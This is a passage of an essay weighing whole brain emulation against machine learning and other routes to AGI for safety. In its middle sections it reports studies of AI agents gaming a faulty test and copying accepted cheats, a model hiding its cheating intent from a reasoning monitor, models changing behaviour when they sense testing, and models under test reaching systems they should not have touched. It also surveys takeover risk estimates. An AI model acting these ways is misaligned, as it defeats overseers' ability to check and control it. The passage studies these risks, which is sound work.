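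One argument for the safety of language models is that they pick up human behaviour from their training text. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* suggests that these models already emulate humans in many regards, and that better memory and continuous learning will make them seem more human. It also expresses doubt that training an AI to act well or to understand ethics will be enough to align it. A model can describe kindness accurately without being motivated to be kind, so the argument from human text depends on how models behave, especially when nobody is checking.

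If text carries over a useful share of human values, emulation loses some of its special advantage. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* raises a related doubt about emulation as a research tool. Its author isn't convinced that emulations would reveal much about human values that people couldn't learn more easily from humans and language models.

### Digital twins and partial emulations

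Another proposal applies the methods behind language models to brains. Mineault and colleagues call the result an embodied digital twin. Researchers would record an animal's brain activity and behaviour, ideally while it moves freely, and train a model to predict later activity and behaviour from earlier recordings. They would then give the model a virtual body in a simulated environment. Recordings never cover every situation, so further training would fill the gaps, much as developers turn a text predictor into a chatbot. The researchers could use a connectome to constrain the model, but they would not need one or have to reproduce the brain cell by cell.

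A twin's safety is supposed to come from the data. Mineault and colleagues suppose that only a small proportion of the possible systems that behave intelligently do so in ways compatible with human safety. They hope that fitting a model to brain activity, and giving it a body, would rule out many of the dangerous ones. Knowing the brain's wiring might narrow the range further, and so might experiments that stimulate neurons and record the effects. They say these assumptions are difficult to evaluate. The method is close enough to ordinary machine learning that a twin could be about as safe as a language model trained on unusual data.

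It is also hard to tell when a twin is good enough. Brain activity, like the weather, may be predictable only for a short time, so a twin could drift from the original without being a bad model. Mineault and colleagues therefore discuss an embodied Turing test, in which a judge assesses whether a virtual beaver behaves like a real one in both familiar and unfamiliar surroundings. A human twin that passed would be a believable person, but advocates of emulation usually want more, since they hope to choose someone trustworthy and get that person's character.

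Emulation researchers tend to treat such models as a less demanding form of emulation. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) divides the emulation talks at a meeting of about sixty people into hi-fi and lo-fi approaches. The hi-fi group includes work on mapping tissue and recording from many neurons, and the lo-fi group includes a talk by Mineault on getting from large neuroscience models to emulation. Foresight Institute also funded a lo-fi project to develop a Turing test for cloned organisms, using precise models of behaviour. On Eth's curve, a lo-fi copy risks landing in the dip. The case for lo-fi emulation depends on human values appearing at a fairly low level of fidelity, or at least on behavioural data bringing them in early.

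A partial emulation reproduces less than a whole person. Mineault and colleagues propose models of sensory systems, from which AI designers could learn how animals perceive things so reliably. They recommend copying selected strengths, such as reliable perception and the human capacity for cooperation, and leaving out the flaws. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* allows that a model of the brain's electrical structure alone, with no ability to learn, might be useful and fairly easy to make. It would be safe partly because, without the ability to learn, it would have less chance to acquire new goals or skills. But it would also be a poor substitute for AGI, and its owners would have a strong incentive to give it that ability.

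### Smarter people, or more time

Human enhancement changes the people who will build an AGI rather than producing one directly. Bostrom suggests genetic engineering, together with better institutions to improve people's collective intelligence and wisdom. He expects machines to overtake even enhanced people, and to do so sooner because enhanced people would make faster progress in computer science. He still thinks enhancement is worthwhile on balance, since more competent people would be in charge of the transition.

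Bostrom is betting that enhancement lowers the risk from whichever AGI comes first by more than the lost time adds to total risk. Enhanced people would still have human bodies and upbringings, and nobody could copy them overnight or run them at a thousand times normal speed, which makes them less dangerous than emulations but also less productive. The main difficulty is time, since a child with edited genes would need around twenty years to become a researcher. Genetic enhancement therefore helps only if AGI is far off or delayed.

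Brain-computer interfaces, which connect a brain directly to a machine, might work sooner because they could help adults. Eth mentions that the neural probes he wants for emulation might also be used to augment people. He also describes a more ambitious proposal to connect AI to the nervous system, so that people supply the wishes and the AI carries them out. Its safety would depend on a person remaining part of the system. But the physical connection would be difficult to make, and the combined system would be slower than a separate AGI because it could think only as fast as the person in it.

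The remaining option is not to build AGI for a long time. Governments would have to agree to a moratorium, detect violations and keep enforcing the rules as the technology became cheaper. The safety of this option depends on whether the ban holds and the other dangers of the period stay small. A moratorium can support other routes by giving gene-edited children time to grow up or emulation researchers time to finish. Anyone who defends emulation by assuming a long moratorium should therefore compare it with enhancement and further waiting, as well as with the language models that the moratorium would stop.

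| Route | Main inputs | What its safety is supposed to rest on |
|---|---|---|
| De novo AI from first principles | Mathematics, AI research, hardware | Designers' understanding, ideally with proofs |
| Large language models | Human writing, machine learning, very large amounts of computing | Human feedback, interpretability, testing, and whatever values the text conveys |
| Brain-inspired AI | Neuroscience, AI research, hardware | Knowledge of human drives, if designers copy those drives |
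| Digital twins | Recordings of brains and behaviour, machine learning, virtual bodies | Brain data and embodiment steering the model towards human-like behaviour |
| Partial emulation | Measurements of selected brain systems, hardware | Limited abilities and a careful choice of what to copy |
| Whole brain emulation | Detailed brain scans, recordings from living neurons, hardware | The values and character of the person copied |
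| Human enhancement | Genetics, brain-computer interfaces, better institutions | More competent people overseeing later AI |
| No AGI for a long time | Agreement, monitoring, enforcement | The ban holding while other risks stay low |

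## How risky the machine-learning route looks

Whether emulation is the safer route depends as much on the risk from large language models as on the risk from emulated people. Bostrom favoured emulation because it should have human motives, people could understand it, and they would have warning before it arrived. Language models can be judged on the same three points.

### Motives

Training rewards a model for doing well on tasks, but a model can sometimes earn the reward without doing the task. A coding model might write a program that recognises the test and prints the expected answer. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it suggests that training has instilled something other than what the developers intended.

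*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this behaviour with 20,111 agents, which are running copies of language models that work through a task on their own. Each agent received a programming problem and tests for its code. One test was faulty, so correct code failed it, and the instructions forbade writing code just to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code and accept the failure, or report the fault.

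Vaid tested agents that were all copies of OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, and 7% of those working alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of their teammates' earlier code, with a label saying whether the system had accepted it. When the file showed an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file held only honest work. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was removed from the team instructions, 4 of 68 team agents did.

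A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file for three OpenAI models.

| Model | Cheated with no accepted cheat in view | With one | With three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, never cheated. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Anthropic's other models may not behave this way, since Vaid cites other work in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

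Catching cheats only partly prevented further cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file, nearly always with a rejection beside it, 59 also cheated. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem with an empty file, at a rate of 70%, compared with 32% for agents that had not. This difference almost disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the habit seems to have depended mostly on the ongoing conversation.

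An emulated person might not do better. Vaid predicted the effect of acceptance from research on people, who are more likely to break a rule after seeing others break it with approval. The models may have picked up this weakness from human text. Vaid tested only AI agents, so the experiments can't show whether human programmers would have cheated less on the same problems. The offence was also fairly mild, since gaming a broken test doesn't show a wish for power. The results come from one kind of programming task, and Vaid had usually planted the first cheat.

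A 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, which Vaid also describes, is more worrying on this point. A monitor checked a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard against it, the model kept cheating but wrote reasoning that hid its intention. Human motives would not protect an emulation from this kind of training. A company that rewarded an emulated worker the same way over thousands of subjective years might well teach it to hide things too.

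There is also good evidence that models understand what people ask of them and usually do it. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, all 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem followed the rule. In one team experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated with one cheater and no warning. One honest warning that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. Agents that didn't understand the rule probably wouldn't respond like that. The models seem to lack a commitment to the rule that survives pressure from their surroundings.

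Companies have also seen failures outside such experiments. Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in 2026 in which models under test got into real computer systems they should not have touched. Anthropic at first described its cases mainly as operational failures, and later put more weight on the models' own biased reasoning and recklessness. Artem Dinaburg, a security researcher whom Hall interviewed, regards the incidents so far as security problems, for which better security practice may be the more attainable remedy. The incidents can be both security problems and the result of reckless models. A good barrier reduces the harm a reckless model does, but we learn little from it about how a more capable model would behave without one.

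Present models probably could not cause a catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which concluded that today's systems cannot make humanity lose control. However, that finding is about ability, so we cannot infer from it what a more capable model with the same motives would do.

### How well people can understand and predict them

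A language model is in some ways much easier to study than a person. Its developers can read all its weights, the numbers fixed by training, and its activations, the numbers it computes for a particular input. They can also run the same test thousands of times and change one word. Vaid did this with the label on a cheat. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, which is good evidence that acceptance was one of the causes of the copying.

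A network's activations are easy to read but hard to interpret. Researchers often use a probe, a small statistical model trained to detect a chosen concept in the activations. Vaid trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, to detect a statement that cheating was permitted. On a scale where 0 stood for working alone and 1 for an explicit statement of permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and agents that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.36 to 0.61 and 0.22 to 0.47, overlap a good deal.

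Vaid takes this as a sign that the accepted record registered as permission inside the model. The result is suggestive, but a probe can show that the activations contain information related to a concept without showing that the model used that information to decide what to do. To establish that, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the behaviour changed. A probe also detects only what someone has trained it to detect, so it is a poor way to discover an unexpected goal. And a result from a small model may not carry over to the much larger ones that companies are trying to turn into AGI. No one can yet read a complete list of a model's goals from its weights.

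Behavioural tests have gaps as well. In Vaid's experiments, a model that seldom cheated alone cheated almost every time in a team, with the same weights and the same rule, so a safety test on single agents would have missed the problem. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said in a lecture that AI systems can become aware that they are being tested, and that they already adjust their behaviour to what they believe the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If so, good test results may partly show how a model behaves under observation.

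The owners of an emulation, like those of a language model, could read its numbers and repeat experiments on it, and an emulated person could also notice a test and behave accordingly. Emulation's advantage would be that we are already familiar with people. That familiarity helps somewhat with language models too, since psychology helped Vaid predict how they would respond to approval. But nobody could have used it to predict that Claude Opus 5.5 would resist a pressure to which several OpenAI models gave way. People also differ from one another, but a person's friends and colleagues usually have years of experience with them to go on.

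### Whether there is time to prepare

Forecasts of AGI made by every common method have moved earlier. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed these forecasts for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. Some credible forecasters, including leaders of AI companies, expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues warn that the methods are immature and that some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of AGI.

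More recent forecasts give much earlier dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher standard than the usual definition of AGI, so their forecast for AGI should be at least as early.

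Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, looked at internal performance data, staffing and computing at Anthropic and interviewed some employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7.

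The estimate is a weak basis for a forecast. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, and progress on those may not carry over to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Still, the forecast does not depend on METR alone. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

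The forecasters first overestimated AI progress and then, if METR is right, greatly underestimated it. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that their forecasts had hardly changed. Even the most aggressive version of their model then gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November.

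Bostrom hoped that people could prepare for emulation because it needs visible investment. Investment in language models is very visible too, but the speed-up that matters most now happens inside companies, where outsiders can see it only if a company lets them in. Even with access, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurement is also getting harder as the models improve.

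Language models therefore do worst on the test of pace. Their motives are mixed, and people can study the models in detail without fully understanding them. Enough research might solve those problems, but if the November forecasts are right, researchers may have little more than a year to do it.

### What the published estimates cover

Several well-informed people have put numbers on the danger. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate as ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and is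 not clearly on track to have one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that he also called the current risks low; his estimate is about systems that companies have yet to build.

Christiano's estimates are for a different event, an AI takeover. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) gives Christiano's definition, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots" on Earth and a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks many people would quite likely die, but a takeover could happen without extinction. In an interview that Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano*, Christiano put the chance of a takeover over the next year at "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought it would be significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions.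 The three-year figure in EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* also assumes that the companies take no proactive steps.

Sceptics tend not to give percentages. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the possibility did not worry him. Axios quotes him as saying that any figure is a wild guess, but that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejects the specific scenario of extinction by 2030 in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He doesn't believe that machines are trying to take over or will be soon. He also argues that a motive and superior intelligence would not be enough to kill everyone, and that nobody has convincingly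 explained the remaining steps. This is a reasonable objection to estimates of extinction, but a weaker one to estimates of permanent loss of control, which would not require machines to kill everyone.

| Person | Event | Period | Condition | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | None stated | Above 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
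| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Developers go at full speed without precautions | Significantly above 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | Three years | Companies take no proactive steps | Near 50% |
| LeCun | "Doom" | None stated | None stated | Much less likely than nuclear holocaust |
| Marcus | AI kills all humans | To 2030 | None stated | No figure, but he dismisses it |

Averaging these estimates would be meaningless because they measure different things. Extinction is only one form of catastrophe, so Hubinger's figure is a lower bound on his estimate of the total risk. The estimates also cover different periods, and ten years contain more risk than one. Christiano's higher figures describe what would happen if companies took no care, which he is trying to prevent. The estimates aren't independent either, because everyone is reasoning from much the same evidence about the same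 few companies. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, has given a figure of 10–20%, but Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

### From an estimate to a baseline

To compare machine learning with emulation, we need to know the risk of catastrophe if machine learning reaches AGI first. These figures instead combine the chance that very capable AI arrives within the period with the chance that it then goes wrong. We can roughly separate the two using Christiano's estimates. He told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover within the year would require superintelligence, and the risk at full speed is above 0.10, then the risk given superintelligence is above 0.10 ÷ 0.33, or about 0.30. Christiano did not do this calculation himself, and the result is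 rougher than either of the guesses behind it. But his 10% figure clearly understates how dangerous he thinks superintelligence would be.

Hubinger's estimate similarly implies a risk of extinction given AGI of a little above 0.10 if AGI is almost certain to arrive within the decade, and above 0.20 if there is only an even chance of that. Either figure would be higher if it included loss of control without extinction.

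The higher the baseline risk from machine learning, the more easily emulation meets the relative standard. If emulation's own risk were 0.15, an invented figure, shifting probability from machine learning to emulation would lower total risk with a baseline of 0.30 and raise it with a baseline of 0.10. With a baseline of 0.01, emulation would have to be almost harmless to be worth favouring on these grounds, but someone who puts the baseline that low because they doubt that machines would take over may well think emulations harmless too.

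The reason the baseline is high also matters. If the main danger is that training gives models the wrong goals, an emulation might avoid much of it. But some of the danger comes from the companies. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports Christiano's complaint that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic. Thieves could steal an emulation from a badly defended company as easily as they could steal a language model, and a company that cut corners in a race would probably do so with emulated people too. Such evidence raises the estimated risk of both routes much more than it widens the gap between them.

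Emulation could help only if it came first, which will probably happen only if something holds machine learning back for years. Safety researchers would then have had those years to work on language models, and the risk from those models might be well below 0.30. Someone deciding whether to fund emulation needs to know the risk from machine learning in that slower world, and none of these estimates, including the most alarming, gives it.

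## Whether an emulated person would keep human values

The case that emulation itself carries a low risk rests mostly on human motives. A perfect copy of someone would be exactly as kind or as ruthless as the original when it was first switched on. Its safety would then depend on who the original was and on what happened to the copy afterwards.

### What the copy starts with

The main attraction of emulation is that nobody has to specify the values, as builders of de novo AI must. A perfect copy of someone who loves their children and hates cruelty would also love those children and hate cruelty, even if no engineer could locate either attitude in the brain. Eth expects a correctly built emulation to be generally safe without much work on AI safety, whereas even large efforts might fail to make de novo AI safe.

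Engineers could also choose whom to copy, and psychologists and psychiatrists could screen candidates before the scan and the emulation afterwards. A candidate would have decades of past behaviour to examine, while a new AI model has no comparable record.

But an emulation would have the values of the person it was copied from, which other people may not share, so a copy of a fanatic would also be a fanatic. Salamon told her audience that emulations have our values and that this has downsides, and showed a picture of soldiers marching.

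The guarantee of human values also applies only when the emulation is first created. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, a 2018 paper on whom to upload first, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy assume a perfect copy but expect its own experiences to shape it from then on. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, but an emulation that could learn as a person does would keep changing, and its character could change too.

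### Ordinary people with unusual powers

Some human motives are bad, and *Superintelligence 27* questions whether human nature is a desirable template. A commenter there proposed taking lessons from elephants, which are clever and neither hunt nor make war. Another replied that elephants kill hundreds, if not thousands, of people a year. More practically, a project need not copy an average human, since it can look for an unusually good one.

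However, people who behave decently usually do so among others who can refuse them, leave them or fight back. An emulated person with enough copies of themselves would need much less cooperation from anyone else. At the 2019 workshop held by Carboncopies, its founder Randal Koene raised the possibility that a lone bad actor could upload and come to dominate the world. The same powers might corrupt someone who was not a bad actor before uploading.

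The power of the first emulations would depend on what they cost to run. Eth cites an estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that emulations might generally think about 1,000 times as fast as people. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 LessWrong memo by djbinder, puts the limit at about five times human speed because the chips would have to synchronise after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time. Each emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a common AI chip, at a cost of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. On the memo's central estimate, all the AI chips in the world in 2027 could run about 5,000 emulations.

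Five thousand copies of one able person would make a formidable organisation, but they could not overwhelm humanity by numbers. Whoever owned the chips could also switch them off. These estimates are rough, and djbinder says that Claude wrote most of the appendices. If the estimates are even roughly right, the first emulations would be much less powerful than the older writers feared. The danger would grow as computing became cheaper.

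Psychologists have little direct evidence on whether such power would corrupt a well-chosen person. In laboratory studies, they often ask volunteers to remember having power, or put them in charge of a partner for a short task, but neither is much like commanding thousands of copies of oneself. Historical rulers are a closer match, but many of them sought power or grew up expecting it, so their record may exaggerate the danger from someone without that ambition. It may also understate the danger, because even an absolute ruler needs soldiers and officials who might desert. Research on how people respond to their peers, which Vaid applied to AI agents, may be more relevant. A team of identical people might be especially vulnerable to a bad example, because a temptation that worked on one would probably work on all of them.

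### Isolation and long lives

At 1,000 times human speed, an emulation would experience a day in the outside world as almost three years. If it asked someone a question and the answer took ten seconds, it would wait nearly three hours. At five times human speed it would wait 50 seconds, which is tedious but bearable.

The closest human cases to an isolated emulation are prisoners in solitary confinement and small crews who spend the winter in Antarctica. They show that isolation can harm people, but they are a poor guide to how much it would harm an emulation, because an owner who wanted to prevent the isolation probably could. Engineers could pause an emulation so that it noticed no wait, which no one can do for a prisoner. They could also run it at normal speed or give it companions who think equally fast.

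Companions would not prevent slower changes. A group that spent centuries of its own time together would presumably develop its own customs, and might lose interest in people, who would seem to take hours to finish a sentence because the group thought so much faster. No human life has lasted long enough to test this. There are conflicting guesses about how immortality would affect an emulation. Feygin and colleagues think it highly probable that an immortal emulation would turn malicious at some point, whereas Salamon suggested that potentially immortal minds might think further ahead and take fewer risks.

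An emulation's speed would matter even if its yearly risk of turning against humanity were tiny. Suppose the risk were 0.1% for each year the emulation experienced, a figure invented for illustration. After 1,000 such years, the chance that it had turned would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would reach that point in one calendar year, while at five times human speed the chance after a calendar year would be about 0.5%. A real person's values might settle down instead of carrying a constant risk. Even so, a safety record of a few calendar months would cover much more experience for a fast emulation than for a slow one.

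### Editing and resetting

Emulated people could change their own brains more easily than we can. Eth accepts that every modification would carry some risk of changing their values, but expects emulations to avoid becoming people they wouldn't want to be. This is reasonable for changes whose effects they could foresee, since someone who values honesty would refuse an edit they knew would remove it.

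Few edits to an emulated person would be labelled as changes to their values. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* points out that minor biochemical changes already alter personality and thinking substantially, and that making someone much smarter would be a far larger intervention. A person might also accept a hundred small changes one by one and end up with values they would have rejected at the start. An emulation could test an edit on a copy first and let the unedited version decide whether to keep it. This would catch obvious damage, though perhaps not a change that took years to affect behaviour.

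There would also be pressure to accept some damage to an emulation's humanity. Jaan Tallinn suggested at the Carboncopies workshop that giving up part of it might bring some other advantage, producing highly capable minds that were not quite human. The argument from inherited values is therefore strongest for unedited emulations, but their owners and rivals would have reasons to prefer edited ones.

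Resetting would prevent this kind of drift. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes an owner who saves an emulation in a known state, runs copies of it briefly, then deletes them and starts again from the saved version. The owner could first learn where the copies' loyalties lay through psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. In the example above, no copy would run long enough for the yearly risk to build up.

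But the owner would choose which loyalties to preserve. Shulman imagines billions of copies of one saved mind staffing an army, a bureaucracy and a police force, with perhaps one copy to watch each of the other residents. This arrangement could enforce a liberal constitution or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, but it could also create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". A dictator with a suitable saved mind would no longer have to worry that soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd.

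The scheme needs someone who would accept deletion. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. He notes that the survey did not cover dying while a copy made earlier lives on. That omission may not matter much, because an owner would need only one willing person. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who is ready to die for her country and might be willing to do so a hundred million times.

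He then imagines two countries with weapons of mass destruction. Either could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would consider such a victory a catastrophe, but copies who were used to being deleted, and whose government could replace them after the war, might accept it. They would still have human loyalty and courage, but they would lack the fear of death that usually restrains people from starting such a war.

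In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that keeping copies identical would be expensive, because workers get better by adapting to different tasks and there may be no easy way to merge what they learn back into one mind. He also argues that evolution has already fitted people for loyal teams, so pushing them further might weaken other traits, such as mental agility. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could bring most of the same gains in coordination. Hanson concludes that groups with shared values might become somewhat larger than today, but he sees no reason to expect one to take over the world.

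This is a good reply to the claim that such groups would win in the market. It is less reassuring about dictators, who may accept inefficiency if it keeps them in power, and for whom a secret policeman who never learns anything new may be good enough.

### Hanson's emulation economy

Competition could change the values of the emulated population even if no individual ever changed. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson uses standard economics to picture a world where employers train an emulation for a job and copy it a million times. He told the podcast The Jim Rutt Show that the population would grow until wages fell to near subsistence, so emulations would have to work most of the time. The economy might double every month instead of every 15 years.

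*Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of the book, reports that Hanson expects all emulations to be copies of only a few hundred people, or perhaps a thousand. Most of these people would be among the most productive on the planet, and each might have billions or even trillions of copies. Hanson says that these emulations would reject many values that people now hold dear.

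The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) thinks the selection would go further. He expects employers who can copy anyone to choose the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve without complaint. Such people exist and their motives are human, so copies of them would inherit human values but lack much of what other people care about. This workforce would probably be less likely to seize power for itself, but it might be more likely to help an employer do so.

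Eth finds some encouragement in the same book, where Hanson expects most emulations to be more rational, more patient and less prone to mistakes than people today. There is weaker evidence that they would be more trustworthy and law-abiding. Early projects might well favour ethical people too, but Eth thinks market forces would presumably have a much stronger effect.

At Hanson's pace, even slight differences in growth rate would compound. Suppose two groups of emulations start at equal size. One doubles every month, while the other turns down some work on principle and grows by a factor of 1.9 each month. After five years the second group would have fallen from half of the population to about 4%, although none of its members had become less scrupulous. Salamon worried about a further stage, in which engineers could separate job skills from the parts of a person that normally come with them.

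Governments could limit copying or protect wages. Shulman doubts that a single country could keep such policies for long, because a rival that allowed unrestricted copying might double its economy within weeks and gain a decisive military lead. High costs may delay widespread copying for longer. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that an hour of an emulation's work would cost $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. Nobody would copy emulations for ordinary work until that cost had fallen at least fortyfold.

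Hanson's economy also depends on no cheaper AI taking the jobs in the meantime. His scenario is therefore mainly a risk if emulations dominate for a long period, and a world with only a few expensive emulations could avoid it for a while.

### Choosing whom to upload

The choice of the first person to emulate would matter a great deal, since a project might make thousands of copies of that person. Feygin and colleagues propose inviting volunteers aged 21 to 65 from around the world and excluding anyone with a serious brain injury, a conviction for violence or any of several diagnoses, including antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder. Applicants would then take a long and deliberately tedious series of tests. The finalists would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so that the researchers could observe how they behaved rather than rely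 on how they described themselves.

Living with the candidates is probably the most useful part. Some of the other criteria rest on research about well-being rather than safety. Feygin and colleagues use a standard list of ten types of human value, and favour people who value achievement, stimulation and self-direction because research links these with a sense of well-being. But a contented person is not necessarily a safe one, and "achievement" on this list means personal success by social standards, which is close to ambition. They leave out "conformity", which includes restraining impulses that might harm others. They do also ask for benevolence and concern for everyone's welfare, which are much closer to what safety requires.

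No screening method has a record of predicting how people behave with an emulation's powers. Suppose that 30% of applicants would abuse them. If the tests rejected half of those applicants and a fifth of the others, 21% of the people who passed would be abusers. If the tests rejected 95% of the abusers and still a fifth of the others, the figure would be under 3%. Nobody can currently tell which case is closer to the truth.

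Emulation would offer a better test, because researchers could give a copy what seemed to be real power, watch what it did, and repeat the test with variations. But they would have to deceive a person, which raises the ethical problems that Bradley and Saad describe, and the copy might guess that it was being tested.

Who chooses the person to upload matters as much as how they choose. Eth expects early emulations to be more ethical than average, because more people would want to upload someone better than themselves than would want to upload someone worse, and because there would probably be a public debate about whom to upload. But Eth admits that unethical people might have the means to get themselves uploaded. The first scans would be very expensive, so the buyer could be a government or a billionaire with a candidate already in mind.

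A project could upload several people instead of one. Feygin and colleagues favour a diverse group, partly so that more people would accept the emulations and the donors would have company. They also suggest uploading a team of AI safety researchers at the same time, to limit the damage if one of them went rogue. Eth hopes that a well-coordinated group from different cultures might begin to approximate "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. A few dozen volunteers would not represent humanity well, but they would represent it better than one person could.

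Whether a group is safer depends on whether its members can stop one another. Suppose each person has an independent 10% chance of turning dangerous.

| Who is uploaded | What it takes to cause a disaster | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| One person, with any number of copies | That person turning dangerous | 10% |
| Five different people | Any one of them acting alone | 41% |
| Five different people | At least three of them acting together | 0.9% |

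Five emulated people are much safer than one if any dangerous plan needs three of them, but much more dangerous if any one can act alone. Someone would also have to control copying, because a single dangerous member could otherwise outvote the rest with copies. The 10% chances may not be independent. If all five run at the same speed for the same owner, whatever changes one could change the others. A team drawn from a single profession might also share that profession's blind spots.

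### Whether people could trust an emulation more than an AI

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* concludes that emulations aren't obviously more trustworthy than AI. One of djbinder's reasons is that people can see much more of what happens inside language models and will have put far more effort into designing, aligning and testing them. Another is that humans may be less trustworthy than the argument for emulation assumes. Even a perfect emulation of a trustworthy person might not stay trustworthy in its extremely unusual circumstances.

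The last point is the most convincing, since speed, editing, resetting and competition would all put an emulation in conditions very different from those in which anyone has known the original. The point about visibility is weaker because engineers could read an emulation's numbers too, although researchers have much more practice at interpreting language models. The results of companies' alignment work also matter more than the effort they have put in, and those results are mixed so far.

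People who want emulation to come before AGI argue that we could trust an emulated person's judgement as much as we trust anyone's, whereas AI does not share human values by default. They admit that emulated people would sometimes behave badly and that enhanced ones might be hard to predict. They think a society with emulated criminals and spies would learn to police its computers, and that emulated people would demand such policing for fear that thieves might copy and enslave them.

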